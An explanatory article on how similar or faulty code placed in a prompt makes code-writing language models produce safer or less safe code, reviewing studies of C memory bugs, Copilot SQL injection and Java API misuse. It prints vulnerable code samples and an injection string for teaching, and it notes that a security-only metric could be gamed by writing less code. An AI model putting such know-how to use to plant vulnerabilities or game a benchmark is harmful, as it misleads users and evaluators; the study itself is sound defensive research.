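# How similar code in the prompt affects the safety of code that language models write

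## Memory safety in C and what a code model sees

Programmers often ask a language model to add functions to an existing program, and the model usually receives part of that program with the request. The new function tends to follow the safety practices of *similar code*, meaning existing code that does much the same job. For example, if a neighbouring function checks a pointer before using it, the new one is more likely to check its pointers too. The effect is easiest to see in C and C++, which leave memory management largely to the programmer. In these languages, one missing check can crash a server or give an attacker control of it.

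### Pointers and how they go wrong

A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and dereferencing it means reading or writing at that address. A NULL pointer points to nothing. A C program that needs memory while it runs calls `malloc` with a number of bytes. `malloc` returns a pointer to a block of that size, or NULL if it cannot supply one. The block stays reserved until the program passes the pointer to `free`. C does not check at run time that a program uses pointers and memory correctly, so four faults recur.

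A *null-pointer dereference* is a read or write through a NULL pointer. The C standard leaves the outcome undefined. Usually the program crashes, but *EXP34-C. Do not dereference null pointers*, a rule in the secure-coding standard of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes a worse case on a mobile phone. The phone's image library, libpng, computed a buffer size as a length plus one. When the length was −1, the size was zero, and the library's allocator returned NULL for a request of zero bytes. A later line then copied the user's data to address 0, which on that processor held the table that controls what happens after an exception.

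A *memory leak* occurs when a program loses track of a block of memory without freeing it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a short example under *CWE-401*. A function allocates a buffer, reads a block of a file into it, and, if the read returns less than a full block, returns NULL without freeing the buffer. Each failure leaks one buffer, so an attacker who can cause failures at will can exhaust the program's memory.

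In a *use after free*, the program frees a block of memory and then keeps using the old pointer. The memory may hold something else by then, so using the pointer can corrupt or expose unrelated data. MITRE's *CWE-416* also lists execution of an attacker's code as a consequence. Freeing the same block twice is a special case of use after free.

An *out-of-bounds access* reads or writes beyond the limits of a buffer. MITRE's *CWE-476*, the entry for null-pointer dereference, includes a code sample with both faults in one line. The sample looks up the host name for an address and copies the name into a 64-byte array without checking that the lookup succeeded or that the name fits.

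A *guard* is a check that prevents such an operation, for example by testing a pointer against NULL or a length against a buffer's size. The check has to come before the operation. In version 2.6.30 of the Linux kernel, a network driver read a field through a pointer and tested the pointer for NULL a few lines later. As SEI explains, the compiler could take the earlier read to imply that the pointer was valid and delete the test. The running kernel might then have no guard, even though the source code had one.

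### One function in two versions

The C function below returns a copy of an item's label. `LABEL_MAX` is 32, so the longest label that fits has 31 characters, plus the zero byte that ends a C string.

```c
char *copy_label(const struct item *it)
{
    char *out = malloc(LABEL_MAX);
    memset(out, 0, LABEL_MAX);
    strcpy(out, it->label);
    return out;
}
```

The second version does the same job with guards.

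```c
/* Returns NULL on failure. The caller frees the result. */
char *copy_label(const struct item *it)
{
    char *out;

    if (it == NULL || it->label == NULL)
        return NULL;
    if (strlen(it->label) >= LABEL_MAX)
        return NULL;
    out = malloc(LABEL_MAX);
    if (out == NULL)
        return NULL;
    memset(out, 0, LABEL_MAX);
    strcpy(out, it->label);
    return out;
}
```

Given an item with the label "bolt", both versions return a fresh copy of "bolt", and both would pass a test suite built from typical items. They differ when `malloc` fails, when the caller passes NULL or an item without a label, and when a label has 32 or more characters. In these cases the first version reads or writes memory it should not, and the second returns NULL. MITRE notes that null-pointer dereferences often come from rare error conditions, which testing is most likely to miss.

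The guards don't prevent every memory error. If a caller passes the second version's result straight to `strlen`, a NULL result still crashes the program, but in the caller's code. Neither version frees the copy, because the caller needs it, so memory leaks if the caller never frees it. If the caller frees the copy and another part of the program later uses a pointer to it, the result is a use after free. Safety depends on an agreement between the caller and the callee (the function it calls) about which one tests for NULL, which one frees the memory, and what a failed call returns. The function's first line, which gives its name and types, is identical in the two versions and specifies none of this.

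Projects settle these terms in different ways. According to SEI's *API00-C. Functions should validate their parameters*, the usual discipline in C is to check on only one side of each interface, since checking on both slows the program. Checks in the caller can be faster, because earlier code there may already guarantee that a value is valid. Checks in the callee are in one place and more likely to be consistent, and SEI recommends them for safety and security. They still can't catch every invalid argument, because C has no portable way to tell a pointer to freed memory from a valid one.

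Which part of a program frees a block of memory is therefore mostly a matter of convention. SEI's *MEM00-C. Allocate and free memory in the same module* describes a failure of this convention in MIT's Kerberos 5, an authentication system. Its decoding routines freed their own memory when they hit an error, but did not set the pointer to NULL. Some of the library functions that called them also freed that memory on an error if the pointer was not NULL, so the program freed the same block twice.

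A *memory-safety practice* is a consistent set of rules about who checks, owns and frees memory, applied whether or not nearby code shows them. Even people who maintain a project can lose track of its rules. Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, report an exchange with a maintainer of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Their bug-finding tool, Pulse-X, had flagged a missing guard after a call to `app_malloc`. The maintainer replied that the report was wrong, because `app_malloc` aborts the program when memory runs out and never returns NULL. But OpenSSL had two functions of that name in different files, and the flagged call reached the one that did return NULL. (The maintainer fixed the bug by making that one abort as well.) So whether a call to `app_malloc` needed a guard depended on code in another file, which a person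 or a model writing the call might never have read.

### Latent and manifest bugs

Le and colleagues call a bug *manifest* if it can occur in any calling context, and *latent* if it occurs only when the function's inputs meet certain conditions. More formally, an error is manifest if, from every possible starting state, some run of the function ends in that error. The unguarded `copy_label` has both kinds. `malloc` can fail on any call, and `memset` then writes through NULL whatever the caller passed, so that bug is manifest. The crash on a NULL item is latent because it never happens if every caller in the program passes a valid item. The overflow on a long label is latent for the same reason.

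Latent null-pointer bugs are common and mostly harmless. In an older release of OpenSSL, Pulse-X found 306 issues of all kinds. It reported only 26, leaving out latent null-pointer dereferences except in the program's top-level `main` function. Developers have since fixed 19 of the 26. Le and colleagues looked through the rest and found that many were still in the code and that nobody had a reason to fix them. Pulse-X does report latent leaks, on the grounds that a leak is very rarely the caller's fault.

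The distinction matters in practice for generated code because a function can look fine by itself and fail once it is in place. Lin, Costea and colleagues (2024), in *Whose fault is it anyway?*, give an example from GPAC, a multimedia project. The generated function checks its own allocation, then copies bytes from a pointer named `data` without checking it. This missing check is a latent bug, and the first call works. The existing code that calls the function makes the bug manifest: it frees the data, sets its own pointer to NULL, and passes that NULL to the function on the next iteration of the loop, causing a crash.

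### What the model has to go on

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks one, appends it, and repeats the step. If *c* is the text supplied at the start and *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ are the tokens of a function, the probability of that function is

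P(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *c*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

Training fixes the model's internal numbers, so mainly *c* changes from one request to the next. After the line `out = malloc(LABEL_MAX);`, the probability of the continuation `if (out == NULL)` depends on the training and on the rest of *c*. The procedure doesn't test whether leaving out this guard would be dangerous. The choice of continuation is also usually partly random, so the same request can produce a guarded function on one run and an unguarded one on the next. For this reason, Lin and colleagues had each model write every function five times.

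The *context* is everything the model can read when it writes. It always includes some instruction. In a chat, it also includes the conversation so far, which *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes as covering system instructions, the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies. When the task is to fill a gap in a file, the tool adds code from before and after the gap. Lin and colleagues supplied about 100 lines on each side, along with the missing function's header (the line that gives its name and parameters) and a comment describing the function. A prompt can also contain *few-shot examples*, which are worked examples placed before the task. One-shot means one example and zero-shot means none.

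An instruction seldom contains everything that safe code needs. In another of Lin and colleagues' cases, the request was for a function to free a client's record in openNDS, a program that controls access to a network. The generated function freed five of the record's fields and then the record itself, and it leaked a further field, `cpi_query`. The request hadn't listed the fields. (The function was still safer than one that a developer had previously written, which freed none of them.)

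Code can also reach the context from elsewhere in the repository, the project's full collection of files. In *retrieval*, a tool searches the repository for pieces that look relevant and adds them to the prompt, up to some limit. A *coding agent* is a language model with tools that let it search a repository, edit files and run code over many steps. Each file it opens joins the context. The amount of text a model can take in has grown a great deal. The GPT-3.5 model that Liu and colleagues tested in 2023 had room for 4,096 tokens, including both prompt and answer. In *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of security in generated code, the agents took in 16 to 26 times as much repository text as fits in a retrieved context of about 8,000 tokens.

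With that much text, the context is more likely to include a relevant *safeguard*, which is any code in the project that enforces a security rule, such as a guard or a safe library call. It is also more likely to include an *insecure example*, which is similar code that lacks the needed guard and could be exploited in the same way.

### How researchers judge the result

*Static analysis*, which examines code without running it, can find memory faults in generated code. Liu and colleagues used an analyser called CodeQL, with manual review, and Lin and colleagues used Pulse, a close relative of Pulse-X. Static analysis can follow paths that tests almost never exercise, such as the one where `malloc` fails. Pulse proves that each bug it reports is real, but it can miss others, and Lin and colleagues found memory faults by hand in cases where it had reported nothing. The line it flags is also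 not always the cause of the bug. For the leak in openNDS, Pulse flagged a line in the calling code instead of the function that had skipped a field.

Researchers can instead attack the program with a *proof-of-concept exploit*, an input known to trigger a particular vulnerability. They build the program with the generated code inside, feed it that input, and see whether the flaw shows. For `copy_label`, a label of 40 characters would do. An overflow that small may cause no visible crash, so testers can compile the program with a tool such as AddressSanitizer, which adds memory checks that run with the program. As MITRE points out, these checks find an error only when some input reaches it, and the exploit supplies that input. Surviving one exploit is still narrow evidence of safety. A `copy_label` that checked only the label's length would pass, but would still crash when `malloc` failed.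 Static analysis and exploits can therefore give different results for the same function.

In experiments that alter the surrounding code, the alterations might also introduce or remove the vulnerability themselves. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), researchers prepared a secure and an insecure variant of the similar code around each known vulnerability. They built each variant twice, once with the original vulnerable code at the target and once with the correct patch, and ran the exploit against all four builds. The exploit succeeded in both variants when the vulnerable code was in place, so the edits had not removed the vulnerability.

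Neither kind of security test shows that the code works. A `copy_label` containing only `return NULL;` resists every label an attacker could supply, and an analyser would find no memory fault in it. A study that measured security alone would count it as a success, so a model could improve its score by writing less code. Researchers therefore run functional tests as well, and *A.S.E 2.0* scores the two results separately. The *secure pass rate* is the share of generated programs that pass both a study's functional check and its security test, though studies differ in what they accept as working. Code that passes every functional test but does not resist the exploit is *correct but exploitable*. The first version of `copy_label` is an example if "bolt" is the functional test and the 40-character label is the exploit.

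## The 2024 observation that GPT models adopt the safety habits of similar functions

A 2024 paper on another problem remarked in passing that code models follow the safety habits of similar code. When generated code is added to an existing program and a memory error follows, it is often unclear which of the two is at fault. Lin and colleagues at the National University of Singapore built a tool called SILC (Safe Integration of LLM-Generated Code) to determine this and block the error. They noticed the pattern while reading the many generated functions they needed to test the tool. The functions came from early-to-mid-2024 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. Both models are far behind current ones, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

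### Regenerating functions from real projects

Lin and colleagues started with 28 popular C projects of at least 6,000 lines each and dropped nine that had no known vulnerabilities. From the remaining 19, they chose 49 functions with a past vulnerability. Of these vulnerabilities, 49% were memory leaks, 37% were null-pointer dereferences, and 14% were uses after free. They also picked 53 functions at random that handle pointers and have no known safety problems. Of these 53 functions, 47 come from two projects, GPAC and OpenSSL, so the set has limited variety.

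They removed each function from its project and asked both models to write it again. The prompt contained general instructions, the surrounding code, and the function's comment and header. They describe the surrounding code as the lines before and after "the call", so in some cases it may have shown the code that uses the function, not the functions next to it. Each model wrote five versions of each function, which gave 490 functions in the first set and 530 in the second, or 1,020 in all.

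Lin and colleagues took every version that compiled, put it back into its project, and looked for memory errors both with Pulse and by hand. They compared their findings for the first set with the public vulnerability reports, and the pointer handling in the second set with that of the original function. They did not test whether the functions worked, so the study has no secure pass rate.

### How much of the code was unsafe

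The table gives the results as Lin and colleagues printed them. "Old" bugs reproduce the known vulnerability, and all the bugs are manifest.

| Functions | Model | Written | Compiled | Manifest bugs | Printed bug rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past vulnerability | GPT-3.5-turbo | 245 | 86 (35%) | 33 old, 19 new | 52% |
| Past vulnerability | GPT-4o | 245 | 84 (34%) | 28 old, 18 new | 55% |
| None known | GPT-3.5-turbo | 265 | 211 (80%) | 84 new | 40% |
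| None known | GPT-4o | 265 | 218 (82%) | 75 new | 34% |

Lin and colleagues' counts don't quite support their conclusion that over half of the compiled functions in the first set were unsafe. Adding old and new bugs counts some functions twice. In openNDS, for example, five of GPT-3.5-turbo's functions compiled, and all five reproduced the old bug and added a new one, so the count of manifest bugs is ten. The sum for GPT-3.5-turbo is 52 bugs in 86 functions, which would be 60%, not 52%. If each function counts once, the figures for the individual projects are consistent with 39 to 47 unsafe functions from GPT-3.5-turbo (45% to 55%) and 28 to 40 from GPT-4o (33% to 48%). So "over half" may be right for GPT-3.5-turbo but is too high for GPT-4o.

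The paper also has smaller errors. GPT-4o's old bugs add up to 27 across the projects, but the printed total is 28. The missing bug is probably in c-blosc2, a compression library for which the table lists no bugs but a 100% success rate at blocking them. In the second set, GPT-3.5-turbo's compiled functions add up to 206, not 211, which barely changes the 40% figure. The text also gives the second set's bug rate as 28% to 32%, which matches 75 and 84 bugs divided by all 265 functions each model wrote, including those that did not compile.

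In the first set, the manifest bugs came from 10 functions, and the models wrote safe versions of 29 others. All ten of GPT-3.5-turbo's versions of two functions in freeglut, a graphics library, reproduced the original bug.

### Freeing a client in openNDS

When a device connects to a network that openNDS controls, the program allocates a record for the new client and then validates it. If the client is on a blocked list, the validation code calls `_client_list_free_node` to free the record. Lin and colleagues removed this function. In their description, they asked for one that frees the client's memory in the proper order and, if the client has an ID called a CID, writes a message to remove the CID file.

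The generated version leaks `cpi_query` but is otherwise fairly careful. It checks that `cid` is not NULL before measuring its length, and it frees both temporary buffers it allocates for the message. The five fields it frees are `ip`, `mac`, `hid`, `cid` and `token`.

The description names only one of those five fields, so the model got the others from somewhere else, possibly the surrounding code. OSV's *CVE-2023-41102* (2023) records a fix for earlier leaks that changed both `_client_list_free_node` and `client_reset`, which is in the same file. Its name suggests that `client_reset` clears the same record, so it would be similar code if the excerpt included it.

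The model could also have learned the field names in training, since openNDS is public. According to openNDS's change log, *What's New?* (2024), version 10.2.0, from November 2023, began storing a client's request string in its record and added support for `cpi_query` to the example scripts, so the missed field was probably new. A model that reproduced older openNDS code from memory would free the older fields and miss this one, but so would a model that copied from a neighbouring function that had not been updated for the new field.

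Memorised code can also reflect outdated rules about guards. The generated function calls `safe_calloc`, openNDS's own allocator. Before version 9.9.0, in October 2022, the project's "safe" functions ended the program when they failed, so callers didn't need to test the result. Since that version, these functions have returned an error that callers need to test for.

### Copying from an unchecked pointer in GPAC

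The GPAC developers' own version of `swf_svg_add_iso_sample`, the function that copies from the unchecked pointer `data`, had the same flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-6062* (2024), published on June 17, 2024, describes a null-pointer dereference in this function. That is about a month after the date of the GPT-4o version in the study, so the model could have seen the flawed original in training but probably not the patched one. The flaw does not necessarily crash the program. In the excerpt that Lin and colleagues print, the caller sets the length to zero when it sets the pointer to NULL, so the next call may copy zero bytes from NULL, which has traditionally been undefined behavior in C. The original bug report, *Submit #356314* by a user called Fantasy (2024), shows a run-time checker reporting a null pointer as the second argument of a call, which for `memcpy` is the source of the copy.

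GPAC also had a good candidate for similar code, `swf_svg_add_iso_header`. It is the next function listed in GPAC's *load_text.c File Reference* and takes the same first three parameters, including `data` and its length. If this function was in the prompt, the model either failed to copy its check of `data` or, if it has no check, may have copied the omission. The paper's excerpt shows only the code that calls the removed function, so the example is not evidence for or against the claim about similar code.

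### How SILC traces blame and blocks the error

SILC begins by using Pulse to summarise the generated function. A summary is a set of statements of the form

[*p*] *f* [*ε*: *q*],

where *p* describes memory before the function *f* runs, *q* describes memory afterwards, and *ε* is either "ok" or "err". The statement holds if *f* can really reach every state in *q*, with that outcome, from some state in *p*. When the analysis meets an operation whose safety depends on something unknown, it adds the missing condition to *p* and continues. For the GPAC function this gives two cases:

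data = NULL ⟹ err

data ≠ NULL ⟹ ok

The "err" case is a latent bug, which Pulse alone does not report. SILC attaches a record of whether the existing program or the generated function is responsible for the memory involved. It then analyses the existing program, using the summary in place of the function. When it finds that NULL reaches `data`, the bug is manifest, and the record leads back to the unchecked copy.

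Finally, SILC puts a wrapper around the call. The GPAC wrapper returns an error code if `data` is NULL and otherwise calls the generated function. The openNDS wrapper saves the `cpi_query` pointer, calls the generated function, and then frees the saved pointer. Lin and colleagues call this a mitigation rather than a repair because the generated function itself doesn't change.

The wrappers worked for every bug that Pulse could prove. But SILC blocked only one of GPT-3.5-turbo's seven manifest bugs in GPAC's functions with past vulnerabilities. Pulse had missed the other six, which Lin and colleagues found by reading the code. Some of the study's safety verdicts therefore depend on human judgement.

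### What Lin and colleagues observed

The paper also briefly observes that GPT-4o "thoroughly guards pointer dereferences, even when not required". Lin and colleagues suggest this could explain why null-pointer dereferences were rarer than leaks in both sets of functions. The explanation is plausible for the randomly chosen functions, where 34% of the manifest bugs were null-pointer dereferences and 66% were leaks. It is less convincing for the functions with past vulnerabilities, because leaks were already the most common problem among the functions they had selected.

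Lin and colleagues discuss similar code in two sentences. They report that the safety of generated code correlates with its similarity to the "preamble", which seems to mean the code supplied in the prompt. If the prompt contains functions that do similar things, they write, "GPT adopts the memory safety protocol from the preamble, thus leading to safer code."

They then add that it "is unclear what memory safety practices one-shot GPT follows." "One-shot" probably means a single request with no later correction, rather than a prompt with one worked example, since the prompt they describe consists of instructions and a task. If so, they saw the models pick up a practice from similar code but could not say what practice the models followed without it.

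### Other explanations for the pattern

Lin and colleagues give no number for the correlation and no measure of similarity, and they did not run the models without surrounding code. Their results can't show how strong the pattern was or whether similar code caused it.

They also make a different claim in each sentence. The first compares the surrounding code with the generated code. If the surrounding code is full of guards, generated code that closely resembles it will have guards too, so a link with safety is close to true by definition. The second is about whether the prompt contains functions that do a similar job. Researchers can check this before the model writes anything, so the second claim is the one worth testing.

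Function size is one possible confounder, because short functions may be both easier to write safely and more likely to have similar functions nearby. Size probably had a large effect on whether code compiled. GPAC's functions with past vulnerabilities averaged 205 lines, and only 19 of 160 versions compiled. Its randomly chosen functions averaged 25 lines, and 285 of 340 versions compiled. The effect of size on safety is less clear. Three functions from NanoNNG, a messaging library, averaged only seven lines, yet all 21 versions that compiled had a manifest bug.

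The quality of the project could matter even more, because of how the study defines an unsafe function. Suppose a model writes the unguarded `copy_label` from the previous section in a careful project, where every caller first checks the item and the length of its label, and in a careless one, where some callers pass NULL. The generated code is identical, but the missing guards on the item and its label are latent bugs in the careful project and manifest bugs in the careless one. A careful project is also likely to have well-guarded functions for the prompt to include. Safe results and good similar code would then occur together even if the model ignored the similar code.

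Memorised code could have the same effect. The projects were public and popular, some with as many as 25,000 stars on GitHub, so the removed functions may well have been in the training data. The same developers often wrote a function and the code around it, with the same habits, so a model that reproduced the original function would match the surrounding code in both style and safety. Lin and colleagues suggest training data as one possible reason why the models did better on functions with no known problems.

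GPT-4o's habit of guarding pointers makes the pattern even harder to interpret. A guard in both the similar function and the generated one is not evidence of copying if the model would have added it anyway. Details that vary between projects, such as which error code a function returns or which routine it uses to free a structure, would be better evidence.

### An experiment that would settle it

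A better test would change the similar code and keep everything else the same. Suppose a file contains `copy_name`, which does for names what `copy_label` does for labels. A researcher could ask a model to write `copy_label` under four conditions:

- `copy_name` has its guards.
- `copy_name` lacks them.
- Unrelated code of the same length replaces `copy_name`.
- The prompt has only the header and the comment.

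If the model writes guards more often in the first condition than in the second, the guards in `copy_name` are the cause, because the target function, its size, the project and the callers are the same in both. Comparing each of these conditions with the unrelated code would show whether a good example helps, a bad one harms, or both. Lin and colleagues' remark covers only the good example. The bare prompt would show what the model does by default.

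Testing the same function in every condition does not entirely remove the effect of memorisation. A model that has memorised the original function may write it in every condition, which would hide a real effect of the similar code. Researchers could reduce this problem by using code written after the model's training, or by renaming functions and fields throughout the prompt.

The experiment would also need enough samples. With *N* functions and *n* versions of each per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is at most about

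√(0.5 / (*n* × *N*)),

leaving aside the fact that some functions will respond more strongly than others. For 49 functions and five versions of each, this is about 4.5 percentage points. If only 84 versions compiled in each condition, as with GPT-4o in the first set, it would be about 7.7 points, and a real difference of 10 points would be hard to tell from chance.

Like the 2024 observation, the later evidence in *A.S.E 2.0* is a correlation. Coding agents that had read an insecure example wrote correct yet exploitable code more often, but their own searches determined what they read. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* is more decisive because it compares secure and insecure versions of the same surrounding code in C and C++ projects.

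## Secure, faulty and unrelated examples placed in the prompt

By 2021, researchers had run three of the four conditions proposed for `copy_label`, though with database queries in Python instead of memory in C. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. They asked it for the same function with a secure example in the file, with a vulnerable one, and with neither. Later experiments varied how closely the example related to the task, or put faulty code just before the place where the model writes. The studies from before 2025 used models that are now obsolete, so their error rates don't describe current models, but their designs are still useful because the researchers chose what was in the prompt.

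### Secure and vulnerable examples

Pearce and colleagues' task came from a small web application. Copilot had to complete a function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database and returns the number removed. The risk is *SQL injection*, in which text from a user runs as part of a database command. These two lines show an insecure and a secure way to write such a command:

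```python
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '%s'" % email)
cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = %s", (email,))
```

The first line pastes the address into the command. If someone submits `' OR '1'='1` as an address, the command deletes every subscription. The second line passes the address separately, so the database treats it only as data.

Pearce and colleagues wrote a control prompt and 16 variations, each with one change. They requested 25 suggestions for each prompt, discarded those with serious syntax errors, and used CodeQL to check the rest for SQL injection. They did not test whether the programs worked. The table shows the control and six of the variations.

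| Change to the prompt | Valid programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Secure database function added | 18 | 0 (0%) |
| Vulnerable database function added | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Database password moved out of the code | 25 | 8 (32%) |
| Comment asks for a secure function | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| Comment mentions a fixed SQL injection flaw | 25 | 12 (48%) |
| Misspelled names and comments | 23 | 13 (57%) |

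Adding the vulnerable function had by far the largest effect, raising the share of valid programs that were vulnerable by 70 percentage points. Adding the secure function was the only change that left no vulnerable programs, but its benefit is harder to judge because the control's rate was only 24%. Misspellings changed the rate more than the secure function did, and even swapping "remove" for "delete" in a comment changed it by 12 points. Across the 15 prompts with no added function, 135 of 371 valid programs (36%) were vulnerable. At that rate, 18 secure programs in a row would be very unlikely, so the secure example probably helped.

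Comments about security did not help. Copilot wrote more programs with vulnerabilities than in the control, both when the comment asked for a secure function and when it mentioned a flaw that had been fixed.

These results come from one task, one weakness and one pair of added functions. The suggestions for each prompt also came from a single request, so they may be more alike than independent samples would be. The experiment shows that a vulnerable example can make suggestions much less secure and that a secure one can probably make them more secure, but it doesn't show how often either happens.

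### Related and unrelated examples

Pearce and colleagues never added a function unrelated to databases. *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?* (Zhong and Wang, 2023) came closer to testing similarity itself. It used 1,208 Java questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Each question concerned one of 18 library functions that programmers often misuse and had a published answer that misused it.

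Zhong and Wang checked the models' answers against 41 rules. One rule requires a program to close a file after writing to it, and another requires it to check whether a file exists before creating it. These steps closely resemble memory release and guards in C, although a missing check in Java usually raises an error instead of corrupting memory. Their checker extracts the order of calls and the control structures from the code and reports a misuse if they don't match the rule.

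Code can follow a rule and still be unsafe. Zhong and Wang's sample of correct use opens, reads and closes a file inside a block that catches errors. If the read fails, the program skips the closing line and the file stays open. MITRE's example of a memory leak has the same flaw.

Each model answered the questions with no example, with an example that used an unrelated library function, and with an example that used the same function for a different task. Zhong and Wang wrote the examples by hand and made sure they used the functions correctly.

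The prompt with no example is a poor baseline, because some models often answered it without writing any code. Only 9% of Llama 2's answers compiled. The unrelated example showed the models what form an answer should take, so it is a better comparison for the related one. The table gives the misuse rate among answers that compiled. It also gives the share of all questions answered with code that compiled and had no detected misuse, calculated from Zhong and Wang's figures.

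| Model | Misuse rate, unrelated example | Misuse rate, related example | Clean answers, unrelated example | Clean answers, related example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 39% | 29% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 54% | 27% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, instruct | 59% | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, base | 76% | 64% | 23% | 24% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 58% | 43% | 35% | 37% |
| Llama 2 | 61% | 64% | 31% | 26% |

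With the related example, the misuse rate fell for five of the six models, but fewer answers compiled. For Vicuna and the base version of DeepSeek-Coder, the drop in compiled answers accounts for most of the apparent gain, and they produced hardly any more clean answers than before. The other three clearly improved, and Llama 2 got worse.

The related example resembled the task, but it also contained the rule the model needed to follow. To test whether the rule alone was enough, Zhong and Wang gave GPT-3.5 the rules in words instead of an example. Its misuse rate was 65%, about the same as with no help (63%) and far above the 39% with the related example. As with Copilot, showing the safeguard in code worked better than describing it.

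Zhong and Wang did not test a related example that broke the rules, so their study says nothing about harm.

### Faulty code before the gap

In ordinary completion, the nearest code is often the unfinished function itself. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, tested what happens when that code contains a mistake. They made one set of tasks by changing operators in short programming exercises, such as plus to minus, and another from mistakes in people's submissions to coding problems. On the first set, a single potential bug in the context cut the share of tests passed by CodeGen-2B-mono, a small model for Python, by more than half. Several methods of limiting the damage still left a large gap between results with and without bugs.

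This doesn't show that the model copied the bug, because the altered code remains part of the finished program, and a sensible continuation that doesn't account for it will often fail too. To pass, the model has to detect the bug and work around it. The tests measured whether the programs worked, not whether they were secure.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 known bugs in Java projects. They gave each model the code that came before the faulty line and compared the first line it wrote with the historical bug and the later fix. A line counted as buggy if it matched the bug or resembled it more than the fix. The models wrote about as many buggy lines as correct ones.

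Guo and colleagues report that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical bug, but the counts in their results give 40% (415 of 1,043). The rate ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

The faulty line was not in the prompt, so the models could not have copied it from there. Guo and colleagues attribute the exact matches to memorised training data, and their follow-up test supports this. On a set of newer bugs, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, only 117 of GPT-4o's 567 buggy lines (21%) were exact matches. The newer set contains different programs, so the comparison isn't exact, but memorisation probably explains much of GPT-4o's original figure.

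A model can also write the same line either from memory or by imitating nearby code. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the correct code sets `iterator2` from an object called `p2`, but the historical bug and GPT-3.5's completion both set it from `p1`. If the line above sets `iterator1` from `p1`, as the names suggest, a model that repeated that line and changed only the variable name would also write the bug. Guo and colleagues did not change the surrounding code, so their experiment can't distinguish memory from imitation.

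Commented-out code provides a cleaner test because new code doesn't need to be compatible with it. Programmers often disable code by turning it into a comment, which keeps the text in the file but stops it from running. In *Comment Traps* (2025), Huang, Zhou and colleagues put defective commented-out code in the context of two AI coding tools, Copilot and Cursor. Both tools then wrote more defective code, "reaching up to 58.17 percent".

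The tools copied defects from commented-out code and also completed defects that the comment contained only in part. They still wrote defective code when the comment had incorrect indentation or distracting tags. Telling them to ignore the commented-out code reduced defects by at most 21.84%. A bad function that a programmer comments out but leaves in the file can therefore still lead the tool to write defective code.

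Code that a programmer has removed from a file may still influence what a model writes. Some editors offer *next-edit suggestions*, which predict the programmer's next change partly from recent edits. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *"Tab, Tab, Bug"* that insecure patterns in the context an editor collects, including the edit history, can carry over into these suggestions.

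### A null result with 200 C and C++ functions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found no such effect in C and C++ code. In *SoK*, a survey of security in AI coding tools with some new experiments, they concluded that models do not learn vulnerabilities from code in the prompt. They randomly sampled 200 functions from BigVul, a collection of real C and C++ vulnerabilities. The sample covered 75 CWE classes, and each function came in a vulnerable and a patched version of at most 2,000 characters.

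The six models tested were GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and Llama 4, all from 2025 or slightly earlier. Each prompt included one of the two versions of the function. The main prompt asked the model to study the function, then write a new one in the same programming style but with different names, for a different problem in a different domain. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same weakness as the original vulnerable one. Its instructions named the weakness, set out four steps of analysis, and required a yes or no answer.

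On average, the judge found the weakness in 48.7% of new functions after a vulnerable example and in 45.4% after a patched one. The rate was higher after a vulnerable example for all six models, by 1.0 percentage point for GPT-4o up to 5.5 for Gemini, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

This is good evidence against a very large effect under these conditions, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. With 200 functions per version, the standard error of one model's gap is about 5 points, so Gemini's true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −4 to +15 points. All six gaps are in the same direction, which also hints at a small effect, but the six results are not independent because the models saw the same 200 functions.

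Wu and colleagues' statistical test may also have missed a difference between the two versions, because it treated them as separate groups even though every function appeared in both. A paired test would use only the functions for which the two versions led to different verdicts, and would often be more sensitive.

Their text gives some of the necessary counts. For an average of 47.8 functions per model, the judge found the weakness only after the vulnerable example, and for 31.2 it did so only after the patched one. Wu and colleagues call this symmetrical, but it implies a gap of about 8 points, not the 3.3 in their table. If these counts are correct, a paired test for a typical model would give a result close to the usual significance threshold. The table and the text can't both be right, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

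The judge's verdicts may also be unreliable. Each new function was supposed to solve a problem unrelated to the original, yet the judge reported the original's specific weakness in almost half of them, even after a patched example. Many of these verdicts could be false alarms or point to latent bugs, such as a missing NULL check on a parameter that no caller would set to NULL.

Errors of this kind shrink any real difference. Suppose the judge detects a share *s* of real flaws and wrongly reports a flaw in a share *f* of sound functions. If a share *r* of the functions really has the flaw, the judge will report a rate of

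*f* + (*s* − *f*) × *r*,

so the measured gap between two conditions is the true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4, for example, a true gap of 8 points would appear as about 3.

Wu and colleagues do not say which model acted as judge or how accurate it was on this task. In a separate experiment, their six models scored between 0.61 and 0.66 at telling vulnerable BigVul functions from sound ones, where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.875 on programs written for five security tasks. The judge's accuracy here could fall between these scores or outside them.

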